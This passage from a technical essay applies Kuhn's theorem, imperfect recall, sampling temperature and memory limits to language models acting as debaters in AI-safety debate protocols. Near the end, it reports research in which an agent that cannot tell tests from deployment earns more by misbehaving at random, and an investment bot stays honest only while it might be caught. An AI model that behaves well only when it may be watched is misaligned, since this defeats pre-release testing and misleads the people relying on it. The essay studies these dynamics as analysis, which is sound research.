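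### What Kuhn's theorem adds

The argument so far starts with a sampler and derives a mixture of plans. Suppose instead that we start with an equilibrium in which the honest debater mixes a thousand complete plans in certain proportions. It isn't obvious that a model choosing one statement at a time can do the same, because a plan may link an early choice to a later one.

Harold Kuhn settled this question in 1953. His theorem covers finite games and has two directions:

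- If a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy of that player has an outcome-equivalent behavioral strategy.
- Every behavioral strategy has an outcome-equivalent mixed strategy. This direction needs only the weaker condition that no play passes through the same information set twice.

Two strategies are outcome-equivalent if they produce the same distribution over plays whatever strategies the other players use. In *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), each of the other players may use either a mixed or a behavioral strategy.

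Payoffs depend only on the moves made, so outcome-equivalent strategies have the same expected payoff against every opponent and the same exploitability. Sakos (2025) applies this to equilibria in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, so a finite game with perfect recall also has one in behavioral strategies. Without perfect recall, an equilibrium in behavioral strategies may not exist.

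Kuhn also proved that perfect recall is necessary for every mixed strategy to have an equivalent behavioral one. Foo and Schipper (2025) remark in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks omit this part. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves a similar result for a broader class of games. Whether the equivalence holds for a language model therefore depends on whether the model has perfect recall, which the next section examines.

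A debate with capped turns is a finite game. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 500 tokens per statement, there are about 10^2500 possible statements. *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (Aumann, 1964) extended the theorem to infinite games, such as those that never end or that offer a continuous range of actions. In an infinite game, even a simple rule can require an equivalent mixed strategy to choose among infinitely many plans. Main and Randour give the example of a player who tosses a coin in every round forever.

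### The formula and its proof

The proof of the first direction constructs the behavioral strategy. Let I be one of the player's information sets. Let R(I) be the total probability, under the mixed strategy, of all the plans that make the player's own earlier choices on the way to I. Let R(I, a) be the total probability of the plans that make those choices and also take action a at I. The behavioral strategy is then

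b(a | I) = R(I, a) / R(I).

This is the conditional probability that the player's plan calls for a, given that the plan has called for everything the player has done so far. The opponent's choices don't appear in it.

If R(I) is zero, the formula doesn't apply, but the player never reaches I, so any distribution works. Sakos uses the uniform one. Main and Randour prove more generally that two strategies are outcome-equivalent exactly when they agree at every history that one of them can reach.

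To check that the construction works, take any play in which the player passes through information sets I1, I2, …, In and takes actions a1, a2, …, an. The behavioral strategy makes all of these choices with probability

R(I1, a1)/R(I1) × R(I2, a2)/R(I2) × … × R(In, an)/R(In).

R(I1) is 1, because the player has made no choices before I1. With perfect recall, the player can reach I2 only by taking a1 at I1, so R(I2) equals R(I1, a1). Each later denominator therefore cancels the numerator before it, and only R(In, an) remains. That is the total probability of the plans that make all these choices, which is the probability of the choices under the mixed strategy. The opponent and the judge contribute the same factors in both cases, so the whole play is equally likely under either strategy.

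The cancellation depends on perfect recall. If a player could reach I2 through different choices of its own without knowing which it had made, there would be no single value of R(I2) to divide by.

In the other direction, a behavioral strategy b gives a mixed strategy if the player chooses a whole plan by drawing an action from b independently at every information set. The probability of a plan is then the product of b(a | I) over all the player's information sets, where a is the action the plan takes at I. The probability of a particular play is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that agree with it. In that sum, the probabilities of the choices at information sets outside the play add up to 1, so they drop out.

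Behavioral strategies are much easier to write down than mixed ones. Strass notes that a player with k information sets and m actions at each may need m^k numbers for a mixed strategy but only m × k for a behavioral one. With 20 information sets and two actions at each, that is 1,048,576 numbers compared with 40.

A result by Heymann and colleagues fits the noise table even more closely. They divide a player into agents who each make one decision, and prove that under perfect recall, every mixed strategy is equivalent to one in which each agent picks its own rule independently. In the noise table, each position is an agent. Its row fixes a rule for choosing one token after any possible history, and the rows are independent.

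### A debater with three plans

Suppose a debater makes two arguments in the course of a debate and mixes three plans:

- history, then statistics, with probability 1/2
- history, then an anecdote, with probability 1/4
- statistics, then an anecdote, with probability 1/4

The first two plans open with history, so the debater should open with history with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and with statistics with probability 1/4. After opening with history, it should continue with statistics with probability

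(1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3

and with an anecdote with probability (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. After opening with statistics, it should always continue with an anecdote.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probabilities of the original plans. For example, history followed by statistics has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The opponent's reply between the two arguments doesn't change this. If the opponent answers an opening about history with a challenge 90% of the time, the sequence of history, challenge, statistics has probability 3/4 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.45, the same as the 1/2 × 0.9 under the mixed strategy.

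The debater has to take its opening into account when it chooses its second argument. Under the three plans, the second argument is statistics half the time and an anecdote half the time. A debater that chose its second argument by tossing a fair coin would match these frequencies but play a different strategy. It would open with history and follow with statistics in only 3/8 of debates, rather than half, and it would use statistics twice in 1/8 of debates, which none of the plans allows.

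A noise table for this debater produces a slightly different mixture from the one we started with. One row determines the opening, and another determines what would follow history. The table therefore settles what the debater would say after history even when it opens with statistics. Its complete plans are:

| Opening | What would follow history | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| History | Statistics | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |
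| History | Anecdote | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| Statistics | Statistics | 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 |
| Statistics | Anecdote | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 |

The last two plans differ only in a situation that doesn't arise when the debater opens with statistics. Together they have probability 1/4, as the original third plan did.

A real model can't match this strategy exactly, because the formula for token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. After opening with statistics, the debater should use an anecdote with probability 1, but a model always has some chance of producing a word that no plan contains.

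Strays do little harm if they are rare. Suppose the chance of a stray is 0.0001 per token and the debater writes 400 tokens. The chance of at least one stray is then about 4%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, strays can change the expected payoff by at most about 0.04.

### Does a player have to intend to randomize?

It may seem strange to say that a language model plays a mixed strategy, because the model does not decide to be unpredictable the way a poker player who bluffs a third of the time does. A program outside the model draws the random numbers.

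Outcome-equivalence is a relation between distributions over plays, regardless of how a player came to have its distribution. Main and Randour define it without reference to the players' objectives or payoffs. An opponent has the same best response, and wins just as often, against the sampler as against a person deliberately rolling dice with the same probabilities. The value of a game and the exploitability of a strategy depend only on these best responses and win rates.

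Game theory has other cases of mixing without intent. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can arise among players who never randomize. Each has slightly different payoffs that the others can't see, and each takes the action that is best for it. To an opponent who doesn't know those payoffs, the player's actions look random in about the proportions of the mixed equilibrium. Ravfogel and colleagues trace the Gumbel-max view of language models to a similar model in psychology. In 1927, Louis Thurstone described a person as choosing whichever option has the highest value after random noise is added.

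A related worry is that a mixed strategy is a choice among complete plans, and the model has never computed a complete plan. Foo and Schipper similarly find mixed strategies less compelling for players who are unaware of some of a game's actions, because they can't choose in advance among plans that include those actions. Such players can mix over partial plans and reconsider when they discover new actions. Foo and Schipper still prove that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral one, provided the player has perfect recall and doesn't form false beliefs about past events. For a language model, the complete plans are only a way of describing the noise table, and the model needs only a distribution for the current history.

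The objection would be stronger if it were about the probabilities themselves, because the equivalence shows only that a sampler always plays some mixed strategy, which may be a bad one.

### Temperature changes the strategy

The person running a model can change its strategy without changing its weights, because the probabilities also depend on the temperature. In the rebuttal game from the last section, the honest side should prepare R1 with probability 2/3, which lets it win at least 2/3 of the time. Suppose training has produced a model that prepares R1 with exactly that probability at temperature 1, and that a single token decides between the rebuttals.

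At temperature 1, the odds of R1 against R2 are 2 to 1. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so the probability of R1 becomes

p = 2^(1/T) / (2^(1/T) + 1).

The model wins with probability p if the liar uses L1 and 1 − 0.5p if the liar uses L2, so its guarantee is the smaller of the two. At temperature 0.5, the odds are 4 to 1, so p is 0.8. The liar does best with L2, so the model wins 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 of the time. At temperature 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the model always prepares R1 and wins only half the time against L2.

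| Temperature | Probability of R1 | Guaranteed chance of winning | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.081 |
| Very high | close to 0.5 | close to 0.5 | close to 0.167 |

With the Gumbel-max trick, sampling at temperature T is the same as multiplying the noise by T before adding it to the scores, because dividing all the totals by T doesn't change which is highest. McNichols and colleagues multiply their replayed noise by a similar factor to control how closely a revision follows the original essay. At temperature 0 the noise disappears, so every noise table gives the same pure strategy.

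The effect also depends on how the model words its statements, because temperature acts on tokens rather than on arguments. Suppose the model has four ways to begin R1, each with probability 1/6, and only one way to begin R2, with probability 1/3. At temperature 1, it still prepares R1 with probability 2/3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them. The four openings of R1 then have a combined weight of 4 × 1/36 = 1/9, the same as the single opening of R2, so the model prepares each rebuttal half the time. At temperature 0, it always prepares R2, which has the most likely single opening, and a liar who uses L1 wins every time.

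Lowering the temperature can help in a debate where the best strategy is pure. In the vacation debate, Alice named Alaska with probability 0.9 and had an exploitability of 0.1. At temperature 0.5, her odds of naming Alaska rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and her exploitability falls to about 0.012. At temperature 0, her exploitability is zero. A lower temperature also makes stray words rarer. If a debate needs a pure strategy at some points and a mixed one at others, there may therefore be no single temperature that suits every point, unless training has already adjusted the scores.

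Training can make that adjustment if it uses the temperature the model will later run at. To prepare R1 with probability 2/3 at temperature 0.5, a model needs scores that would give R1 a probability of 0.586 at temperature 1. If developers train or test a debater at one temperature and run it at another, the strategy they run is different from the one they trained or tested, and may be more or less exploitable.

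## Does a language model in a debate have perfect recall?

A language model in a debate usually has perfect recall, because the program that runs the debate puts the full transcript into the model's context at every turn. But some debate designs withhold or delete part of that text, and the model may then be unable to reproduce some mixed strategies by sampling at each turn.

A model's only record of a debate is the text in its context, so two positions belong to the same information set when that text is identical. The model has perfect recall if all positions in the same information set follow the same earlier contexts, with the same statements made in them.

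*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) divides perfect recall into three independent conditions: the player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. A debater that sees the full transcript meets all three. The transcript contains the debater's own statements and everything it has read, and it grows with each turn, so the same context can't occur twice in one debate.

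This section covers the text the model receives, not how well the model uses it. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out that a driver with a perfect mental picture of every intersection may still fail to realize he is at the 17th exit, because he can't draw the inference. The next section covers models with that kind of limit.

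### Debates that hide part of the past

A long debate may not fit in the model's context window. If the program drops the oldest statements, a debater may later receive the same text whether it conceded a point in its first statement or denied it. Summarizing the old statements has the same effect unless different histories always produce different summaries.

Such a loss matters only if later choices should depend on the missing part. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a survey of replies to their work, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) mention a person who can't memorize a detailed report but can remember what he should do as a result. Likewise, a summary such as "I conceded the date, so don't contest it" may be enough.

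Sub-debates can also break perfect recall. Suppose a protocol lets the debaters argue about each subclaim in a fresh context that contains only that subclaim. A debater can't see what it said about the other subclaims, so it may call a study reliable in one sub-debate and flawed in the next.

A judge may also question a second copy of the debater separately to see whether the answers agree. It isn't obvious that the copy counts as the same player, but Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that it can be useful to treat all instances of a program as a single agent, even though they have different information. That agent has imperfect recall, because the second copy lacks what the original knew.

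One could instead treat the copies as a team of players with the same payoff. Each copy then has perfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem applies to each one separately. But applying the theorem separately doesn't coordinate the copies' random draws, so the problem is the same under either description.

### One question in two contexts

A small game shows how this can hurt a debater. The debater answers the same yes-or-no question in two fresh contexts, and neither context shows the answer given in the other. Meanwhile, the opponent guesses what the debater will say. The debater wins if its two answers match and differ from the guess.

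If the debater always answers yes, the opponent guesses yes and the debater never wins. With a mixed strategy, the debater can flip one fair coin beforehand and answer yes in both contexts on heads and no in both on tails. Its answers then always agree and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the debater wins with probability 1/2. It can't guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random will match any consistent pair of answers half the time.

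A language model that samples independently in each context does worse. Let a be the probability that it says yes in the first context and b the probability that it says yes in the second. It wins with probability

ab if the opponent guesses no,

(1 − a)(1 − b) if the opponent guesses yes.

The product of these two numbers is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b). Neither factor can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller of the two numbers is at most 1/4. The model reaches 1/4 by setting both a and b to 1/2, but its answers then contradict each other half the time.

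Without a shared coin, the game also has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever probabilities the opponent uses for its guess, either "yes in both" or "no in both" wins at least half the time. So the opponent can't hold the debater's chance of winning below 1/2, but the debater can't guarantee itself more than 1/4. With mixed strategies, these two numbers would be equal by the minimax theorem.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in behavioral strategies only if there is no such gap. If there is a gap, then whatever strategies the players use, one of them can gain at least half of the gap (1/8 in this game) by switching to a different strategy.

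Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful player. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets that choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shooter can score only if the two choices match. This game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where the shooter chooses left both times with probability one half and right both times with probability one half. But they exclude mixed strategies from their analysis, because following one plan through both decisions would require a form of memory.

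### A shared random string

The program can easily give a language model that kind of memory by putting the same random string of zeros and ones in both contexts and hiding it from the opponent. If the debater answers yes when the string starts with 1 and no when it starts with 0, its answers agree, the opponent can't predict them, and the debater wins half the time again. With a longer string, the debater can choose among more plans, so with enough digits it can approximate any mixed strategy as closely as one likes.

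The game still has imperfect recall, because the second context doesn't show what the debater did in the first. The string works because the debater can follow the same rule in both contexts.

The model has to follow that rule reliably. If it does so with probability f in each context, independently, it wins with probability

(f² + (1 − f)²) / 2.

With f = 0.95 this is about 0.45, and with f = 0.5 it is back to 0.25. The draw also has to stay secret, as in the rebuttal game, because a debater that follows the rule perfectly never wins against an opponent who can read the string.

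Designers may not want to provide such a string. If a judge questions two copies separately to catch a liar inventing details, a shared string could help the liar invent the same details twice.

### Deleted private reasoning

To save space, a program may delete a debater's private reasoning before the debater's next turn. Whether the debater still has perfect recall depends on what the reasoning contained.

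If a debater's reasoning only serves to choose a public statement, we can treat the statements as its actions and the reasoning as part of how it randomizes among them. The transcript then still contains every action and observation, so the game has perfect recall, and every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy.

We could also count each piece of reasoning as an action. The debater then forgets some of its own actions, which formally violates perfect recall. But if neither the opponent nor the judge sees the reasoning and it doesn't affect the payoffs, the debater can still produce any distribution over public debates that it could have produced if it remembered its reasoning.

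Suppose the debater with three plans from the last section picks "history, then statistics" in its private reasoning, and the program deletes that reasoning after the opening. On its second turn, the debater can see only that it opened with history. It can choose again at random, using statistics with probability 2/3 and an anecdote with probability 1/3. It will sometimes abandon its original plan, but over many debates each sequence of statements will be as common as if the reasoning had been kept.

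It's different if the reasoning contained an observation, such as the result of a tool call. Suppose the debater privately runs a test that is equally likely to pass or fail, then makes an opening statement. The opponent guesses the result, and then the debater has to state it. The debater wins if it is right and the opponent is wrong.

If the result stays in the debater's context, the debater is always right. As long as its opening reveals nothing about the result, the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the debater wins with probability 1/2.

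If the program deletes the result, the debater can learn about it only from its own opening. It could word the opening differently after a pass than after a fail, but the opponent reads the opening too. Let p be the probability of a pass given the opening, and s the probability that the debater then says "pass". The debater wins with probability ps if the opponent guesses "fail" and (1 − p)(1 − s) if the opponent guesses "pass". These formulas have the same form as those in the two-context game, so the debater can guarantee at most 1/4.

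A mixed strategy would still win half the time here. Before the debate, the debater could flip a coin to decide which of two openings means "pass", and the opponent wouldn't know the code. But a sampled model with no record of the coin flip can't use the code on its second turn. The simplest fix is to keep tool results in the context even when the program deletes the rest of the reasoning. Running the test again also works if it gives the same result each time.

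### The absent-minded driver

In these examples, a mixed strategy does better than independent sampling. Independent sampling can do better when a debater receives exactly the same prompt twice in one debate, for example because a judge repeats a question in a fresh context without saying so. The debater then can't tell whether it has already answered, which game theorists call absentmindedness.

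Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who plans his trip home while sitting in a bar. He needs to take the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

He has two pure strategies. "Always exit" takes the first exit and earns 0, while "always continue" earns 1. A mixed strategy picks one of these before he leaves, so it can't earn more than 1 on average. But he can also toss a fair coin at each intersection, which earns

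1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25.

More generally, if he continues with probability c at each intersection, he earns an average of 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c². This is highest at c = 2/3, so he should exit with probability 1/3, which earns an average of 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that in a one-player decision problem, a behavioral strategy can do better than every pure strategy only if there is absentmindedness. This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem, which guarantees an equivalent mixed strategy for every behavioral strategy only when there is no absentmindedness.

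A language model that receives the same prompt twice repeats its answer if the seed is the same and draws independently if the seed is fresh, so the seeds determine which kind of strategy it can play. The table shows the best guarantee in each case:

| | Temperature 0 | Same seed both times | Fresh seed each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two matching answers** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Absent-minded driver** | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

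So neither way of handling the seeds is always better. With a full transcript this choice doesn't arise, since no prompt occurs twice.

### Does the driver have a reason to change his mind?

Piccione and Rubinstein considered the example a paradox. Suppose the driver can't randomize and has planned to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would then earn 2 on average, compared with 1 for continuing, so he wants to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

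The problem remains if he can randomize. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so when he arrives at an intersection, he should assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. If he could now choose a new probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, he would choose only 1/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. In their view, the driver controls only what he does at his current intersection and should take his behavior at the other one as given. If he exits, he earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. If he continues from the first intersection, he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and if he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing therefore also earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average, so he has no reason to deviate from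 his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that this is the only reasonable way to think about the driver. The dispute matters less once training has fixed a debater's probabilities, because the developer is like the driver planning at the bar, whose best strategy has an expected payoff of 4/3.

The developer may also be able to change the game. Itzhak Gilboa, in another reply, treated the driver as two separate agents who are equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein note that these agents have an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. This earns 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2, which is more than the original driver can average. In a debate, the program could recreate this by randomly labeling one prompt "A" and the other "B". If the labels also showed the order of the prompts, the debater could earn 4 every time.

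### AI agents as forgetful players

Economists have long studied forgetful players as models of people and organizations. Recent work applies the same mathematics to AI agents, partly because developers can decide exactly what an agent forgets. Schlegel and Sun consider language models that commit to forgetting what they read, with secure hardware enforcing the deletion. A buyer's model could then inspect an invention and forget it if the buyer declines to pay.

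Imperfect recall also applies to tests of AI agents before release. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe an agent that can't tell whether it is in a test or in the real world. In their simplest example, the agent earns 10 for bad behavior after release and 1 for good behavior, but nothing if it behaves badly in a test. The tester can run up to two tests.

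Suppose each test takes place with probability 4/5, provided the agent passed any earlier one. An agent that behaves well with probability g then earns

(10 − 9g) × (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

on average. Always behaving badly earns 2 and always behaving well earns 1, but behaving well about 55% of the time earns about 2.43. As with the driver, the agent does best by randomizing independently each time.

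Remembering more can leave a player worse off. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investment bot that offers a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly throughout, because it might be caught cheating during the trial, and so the customer trusts it. With perfect recall, the bot would wait until the trial had ended and then take the money. The customer, expecting this, would walk away, and both would be worse off.

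In a zero-sum debate, gaining recall can't lower what a debater can guarantee, because the debater can ignore the extra information. Berker and colleagues show that the ratio of a player's payoff with perfect recall to its payoff without it can be arbitrarily large. In the two-context game, letting the debater see its first answer before giving its second would raise what it can guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2.

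### Finding a good strategy without perfect recall

Imperfect recall also makes games much harder to solve. If a player has perfect recall and no opponent, an algorithm can find its best strategy in polynomial time, so the running time grows moderately with the size of the game tree. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The problem is NP-hard even without absentmindedness and with only two actions at each information set.

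The difficulty comes from multiplying the player's own probabilities together, as in ab and 4c − 3c² above. With many information sets, the payoff is a polynomial in many variables that may have many local peaks.

When a forgetful player faces an opponent, the game may have no equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show that deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which only one player is forgetful. Allowing a small error makes the problem easier, but it remains at least NP-hard.

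They also study a weaker solution, in which a player can't gain by changing its action at a single decision while keeping its strategy everywhere else. Aumann, Hart and Perry judged the driver by the same standard. Such a solution always exists, but it may be a poor one. Suppose a debater without an opponent earns 2 if it answers "right" in both of two contexts, 1 if it answers "left" in both, and 0 otherwise. Always answering "left" is a solution, because changing either answer alone lowers the payoff to 0. Raising the 2 can make the gap between this solution and the best strategy arbitrarily large.

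Imperfect-recall games are easier to solve when players forget only in certain ways. A player has *A-loss recall* if, roughly, everything it forgets follows from forgetting its own earlier actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) describes games with A-loss recall as the largest class of imperfect-recall games previously known to be solvable in polynomial time, and extends that class.

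In practice, approximate methods can also work well. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms on 61 single-player problems, including simulated tests like the one above. A commercial solver that searches for the optimum finished on only 28% of them. Methods that improve a strategy step by step, as training does, finished on many more, including some with millions of positions. In the results reported in detail, these step-by-step methods found an optimal strategy every time the optimum was known. But Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem on which all of these methods stop at a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

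None of the 61 problems involves a language model or an opponent that adapts. The algorithms also store a separate set of probabilities for every information set, which isn't feasible for a debate in ordinary language.

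## What if the model cannot store or compute what Kuhn's theorem needs?

By Kuhn's theorem, every mixed strategy for a debater with perfect recall has an equivalent behavioral strategy, but a real debater may be unable to carry it out. It may need much more memory than the mixed strategy, or a calculation that nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Private notes that last from turn to turn can solve both problems. A debater may also have too few random bits, although a short seed is probably enough against an opponent with limited computing power.

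### Debaters as finite-memory machines

Main and Randour studied Kuhn's theorem for players with finite memory. They describe a player as a machine with a limited number of memory states and three rules. The first rule chooses the starting memory state, the second chooses an action based on the memory state and the situation in the game, and the third updates the memory state after every move by either player. Each rule may be fixed or random.

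A random starting state gives a mixed strategy, because the machine makes one random choice and then follows a fixed plan. Random actions give a behavioral strategy. Random updates also let the player make a private random choice partway through the game and remember it. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) likewise lists a third model of randomized strategy besides the mixed and behavioral ones.

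The table orders these machines from weakest to strongest. Each machine can produce every distribution over plays that the machines above it can, and some that they can't. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since Main and Randour don't discuss language models. It treats the text in the model's context as the memory state.

| What is random | A debater that works this way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Temperature 0, no private text |
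| Starting state | Temperature 0, with a private random string in the context |
| Actions | Fresh sampling, no private text kept between turns |
| Starting state and actions | Fresh sampling, with a private random string in the context |
| Updates, together with the starting state, the actions or both | Fresh sampling, with private reasoning kept between turns |

A machine that randomizes only its updates can't be ranked in this order, because it can do some things that require random updates but can't randomize its first move.

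### Remembering a secret choice

According to the table, a machine with random actions can imitate any machine with a random starting state. But it may need exponentially more memory. Main and Randour prove this with a game that is easy to retell as a debate.

Suppose Alice secretly picks one of 20 studies to attack. At any time, Bob can ask whether she picked a particular study, and she answers truthfully. Eventually he asks her to name it. If Alice picks the study at random before the debate, she needs only 20 memory states, one for each study.

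Without a private choice at the start, Alice has to invent her answers as she goes along, with the same probabilities as if she had picked in advance. When Bob asks about a first study, she should say yes with probability 1/20. If she says no, she should say yes to a second study with probability 1/19, and to a third with probability 1/18. The third study is then the chosen one with probability

19/20 × 18/19 × 1/18 = 1/20,

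as it should be. But if Bob returns to a study she has denied, she must deny it again, and when he asks for the name, she must choose among the studies she hasn't denied. She therefore needs a different memory state for every set of studies that may be left, which makes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 states instead of 20.

Main and Randour's general construction works the same way. For each possible starting state of the original machine, the new machine records either the memory state the original would now be in or that the history has ruled out that starting state. It then chooses an action using the formula from the proof of Kuhn's theorem, with the remaining starting states as the list of plans. If the original machine has n memory states and may start in any of them, the new one may have up to (n + 1)^n memory states. Main and Randour's game shows that at least 2^n − 1 are sometimes necessary.

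Alice can avoid this growth by randomizing her memory updates. She answers Bob's first question with the right probabilities and, if she says no, privately picks one of the other 19 studies and keeps that choice. This takes 21 memory states, one more than the original machine needs. Main and Randour prove that one extra state is always enough to replace a random start if the machine can randomize its updates.

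For a language model, this means writing the chosen study in its private reasoning and keeping that text for later turns, so that the reasoning works as random memory. If the program deletes the reasoning after each turn, the model must again work out which studies it could still have picked.

A machine can do all its randomizing in private. In one of Main and Randour's examples, a player chooses among three actions in each of three situations, with different probabilities in each. They replace this player with one that privately draws one of four rules, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and draws again after every move. Each rule fixes an action for every situation, so the player's actions involve no randomness beyond the draw. Similarly, a debater could sample its private reasoning and then write its public statement at temperature 0.

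The number of states grows exponentially, but Alice needs only 20 yes-or-no marks to record which studies she has denied, and a full transcript already contains this information. The growth matters mainly if the program shortens the transcript. A summary such as "Alice has denied several studies" omits which ones, while a private note of the chosen study would take only a few words. Even with a full transcript, Alice still has to calculate the right probabilities from it.

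### What changes when debates end

Main and Randour study games that never end. Their proofs that some machines are strictly stronger than others depend on the games never ending, except where the difference comes from the restriction on the first move.

A player who tosses a coin in every round forever is mixing infinitely many plans. A machine that can randomize in every round needs only one memory state to do this, but one that randomizes only at the start would need infinitely many memory states.

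Main's *The Many Faces of Strategy Complexity* gives an example that resembles endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent. A player who randomizes every move can be certain of winning infinitely many rounds. A player who only draws one of finitely many plans at the start can't be certain of this, because the opponent can pick one of those plans and beat it in every round, and the player may have drawn that plan.

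Another example shows that a random start lets a finite-memory machine play a strategy that it can't play with random actions alone. Suppose a debater privately tosses a coin before the debate. On heads, it never concedes. On tails, it concedes with probability 1/2 on each turn. As the debate continues without a concession, heads becomes more likely, so the probability of conceding on the next turn falls from 1/4 to 1/6, then 1/10, then 1/18 and so on. A machine with finite memory, a fixed start and fixed updates can't keep lowering this probability forever. Either it never concedes after some turn, or it is certain to concede eventually.

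If the debate has a last turn, these differences become differences in memory. Over ten turns, the debater that may concede needs ten probabilities, which a machine can store in ten memory states that count the turns. A machine that randomizes only at the start can reproduce ten coin tosses if it has 2^10 = 1,024 starting states. Both kinds of machine can therefore play any mixed strategy in a finite debate if they have enough memory, so the practical question is how much they need.

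### A secret that is hard to recompute

A debater may have the whole transcript and still be unable to compute its next move. The following game illustrates this, but it is not a proposed debate protocol.

1. Alice picks two large prime numbers at random and publishes their product.
2. Bob submits a guess at the primes, which Alice doesn't see.
3. Alice states the primes. She wins if she is right and Bob is wrong.

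With small numbers, she might pick 53 and 61 and publish their product, 3,233. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a product hundreds of digits long. A one-way function is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

If Alice keeps the primes in her private notes, she can read them out on her second turn. Bob can't find them, so she wins almost every time. She is playing a mixed strategy in which each pair of primes is a complete plan.

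Alice also has perfect recall of everything she has said and seen, so Kuhn's theorem gives her an equivalent behavioral strategy. The first step is easy, because she can pick two primes, publish their product and forget them. In the second step, she has to give each possible answer with the probability that her plan calls for it, given the published number. Only one pair of primes gives 3,233, so she should say "53 and 61" with probability 1, but she has to factor the number to find that answer. So if the program deletes her notes, the equivalent strategy still exists, but she can't carry it out.

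Alice could use primes that she has memorized together with their product. But if Bob knows her weights, he can run the same model on the same product. Suppose she recovers the primes from the published number with probability s. Bob can then recover them with probability s too, and if their draws are independent, Alice wins with probability

s(1 − s),

which is at most 1/4. Whatever she can work out from the public transcript alone, Bob can work out as well.

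If Bob has unlimited computing power, he can factor the number, and Alice never wins, with or without notes. Ordinary game theory assumes unlimited computing power, so under it the game has a value of 0 and her two strategies are equivalent. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes the same contrast for commitment schemes, which are cryptographic methods of fixing a choice without revealing it. A player with limited computing power learns nothing about the choice from the published string, but an unlimited player can work out the choice from it.

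Cryptographers use Kuhn's theorem to analyze interactive programs. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) treats such a program as a mixed strategy and then represents it by an equivalent behavioral one. The behavioral strategy accurately describes what the other players will see, but the program still needs its private memory to run.

Alice doesn't have to store the primes. A hidden random string like the one in the last section would also work, if she generates the primes from it by a fixed procedure that she can repeat on her second turn. The string has to be in her context on both turns, because the model can't use a seed that only the sampling program can read.

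Limits on computation can even leave a game without an equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) considers families of ever larger zero-sum games whose players must run in time polynomial in the size of the game. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, then for every ε some family has no equilibrium in polynomial-time strategies, even if players ignore gains smaller than ε. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because the theorem applies to finite sets of strategies and there are infinitely many polynomial-time programs. Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem by giving each player a finite set of strategies and letting the prover commit first.

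### Playing with too few random bits

A debater that knows the right probabilities still needs a source of randomness, and it may need a lot of randomness to play many rounds. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows how much a simple game requires. In each round, two players choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium over n rounds, both players toss a fair coin every round, so each needs n random bits.

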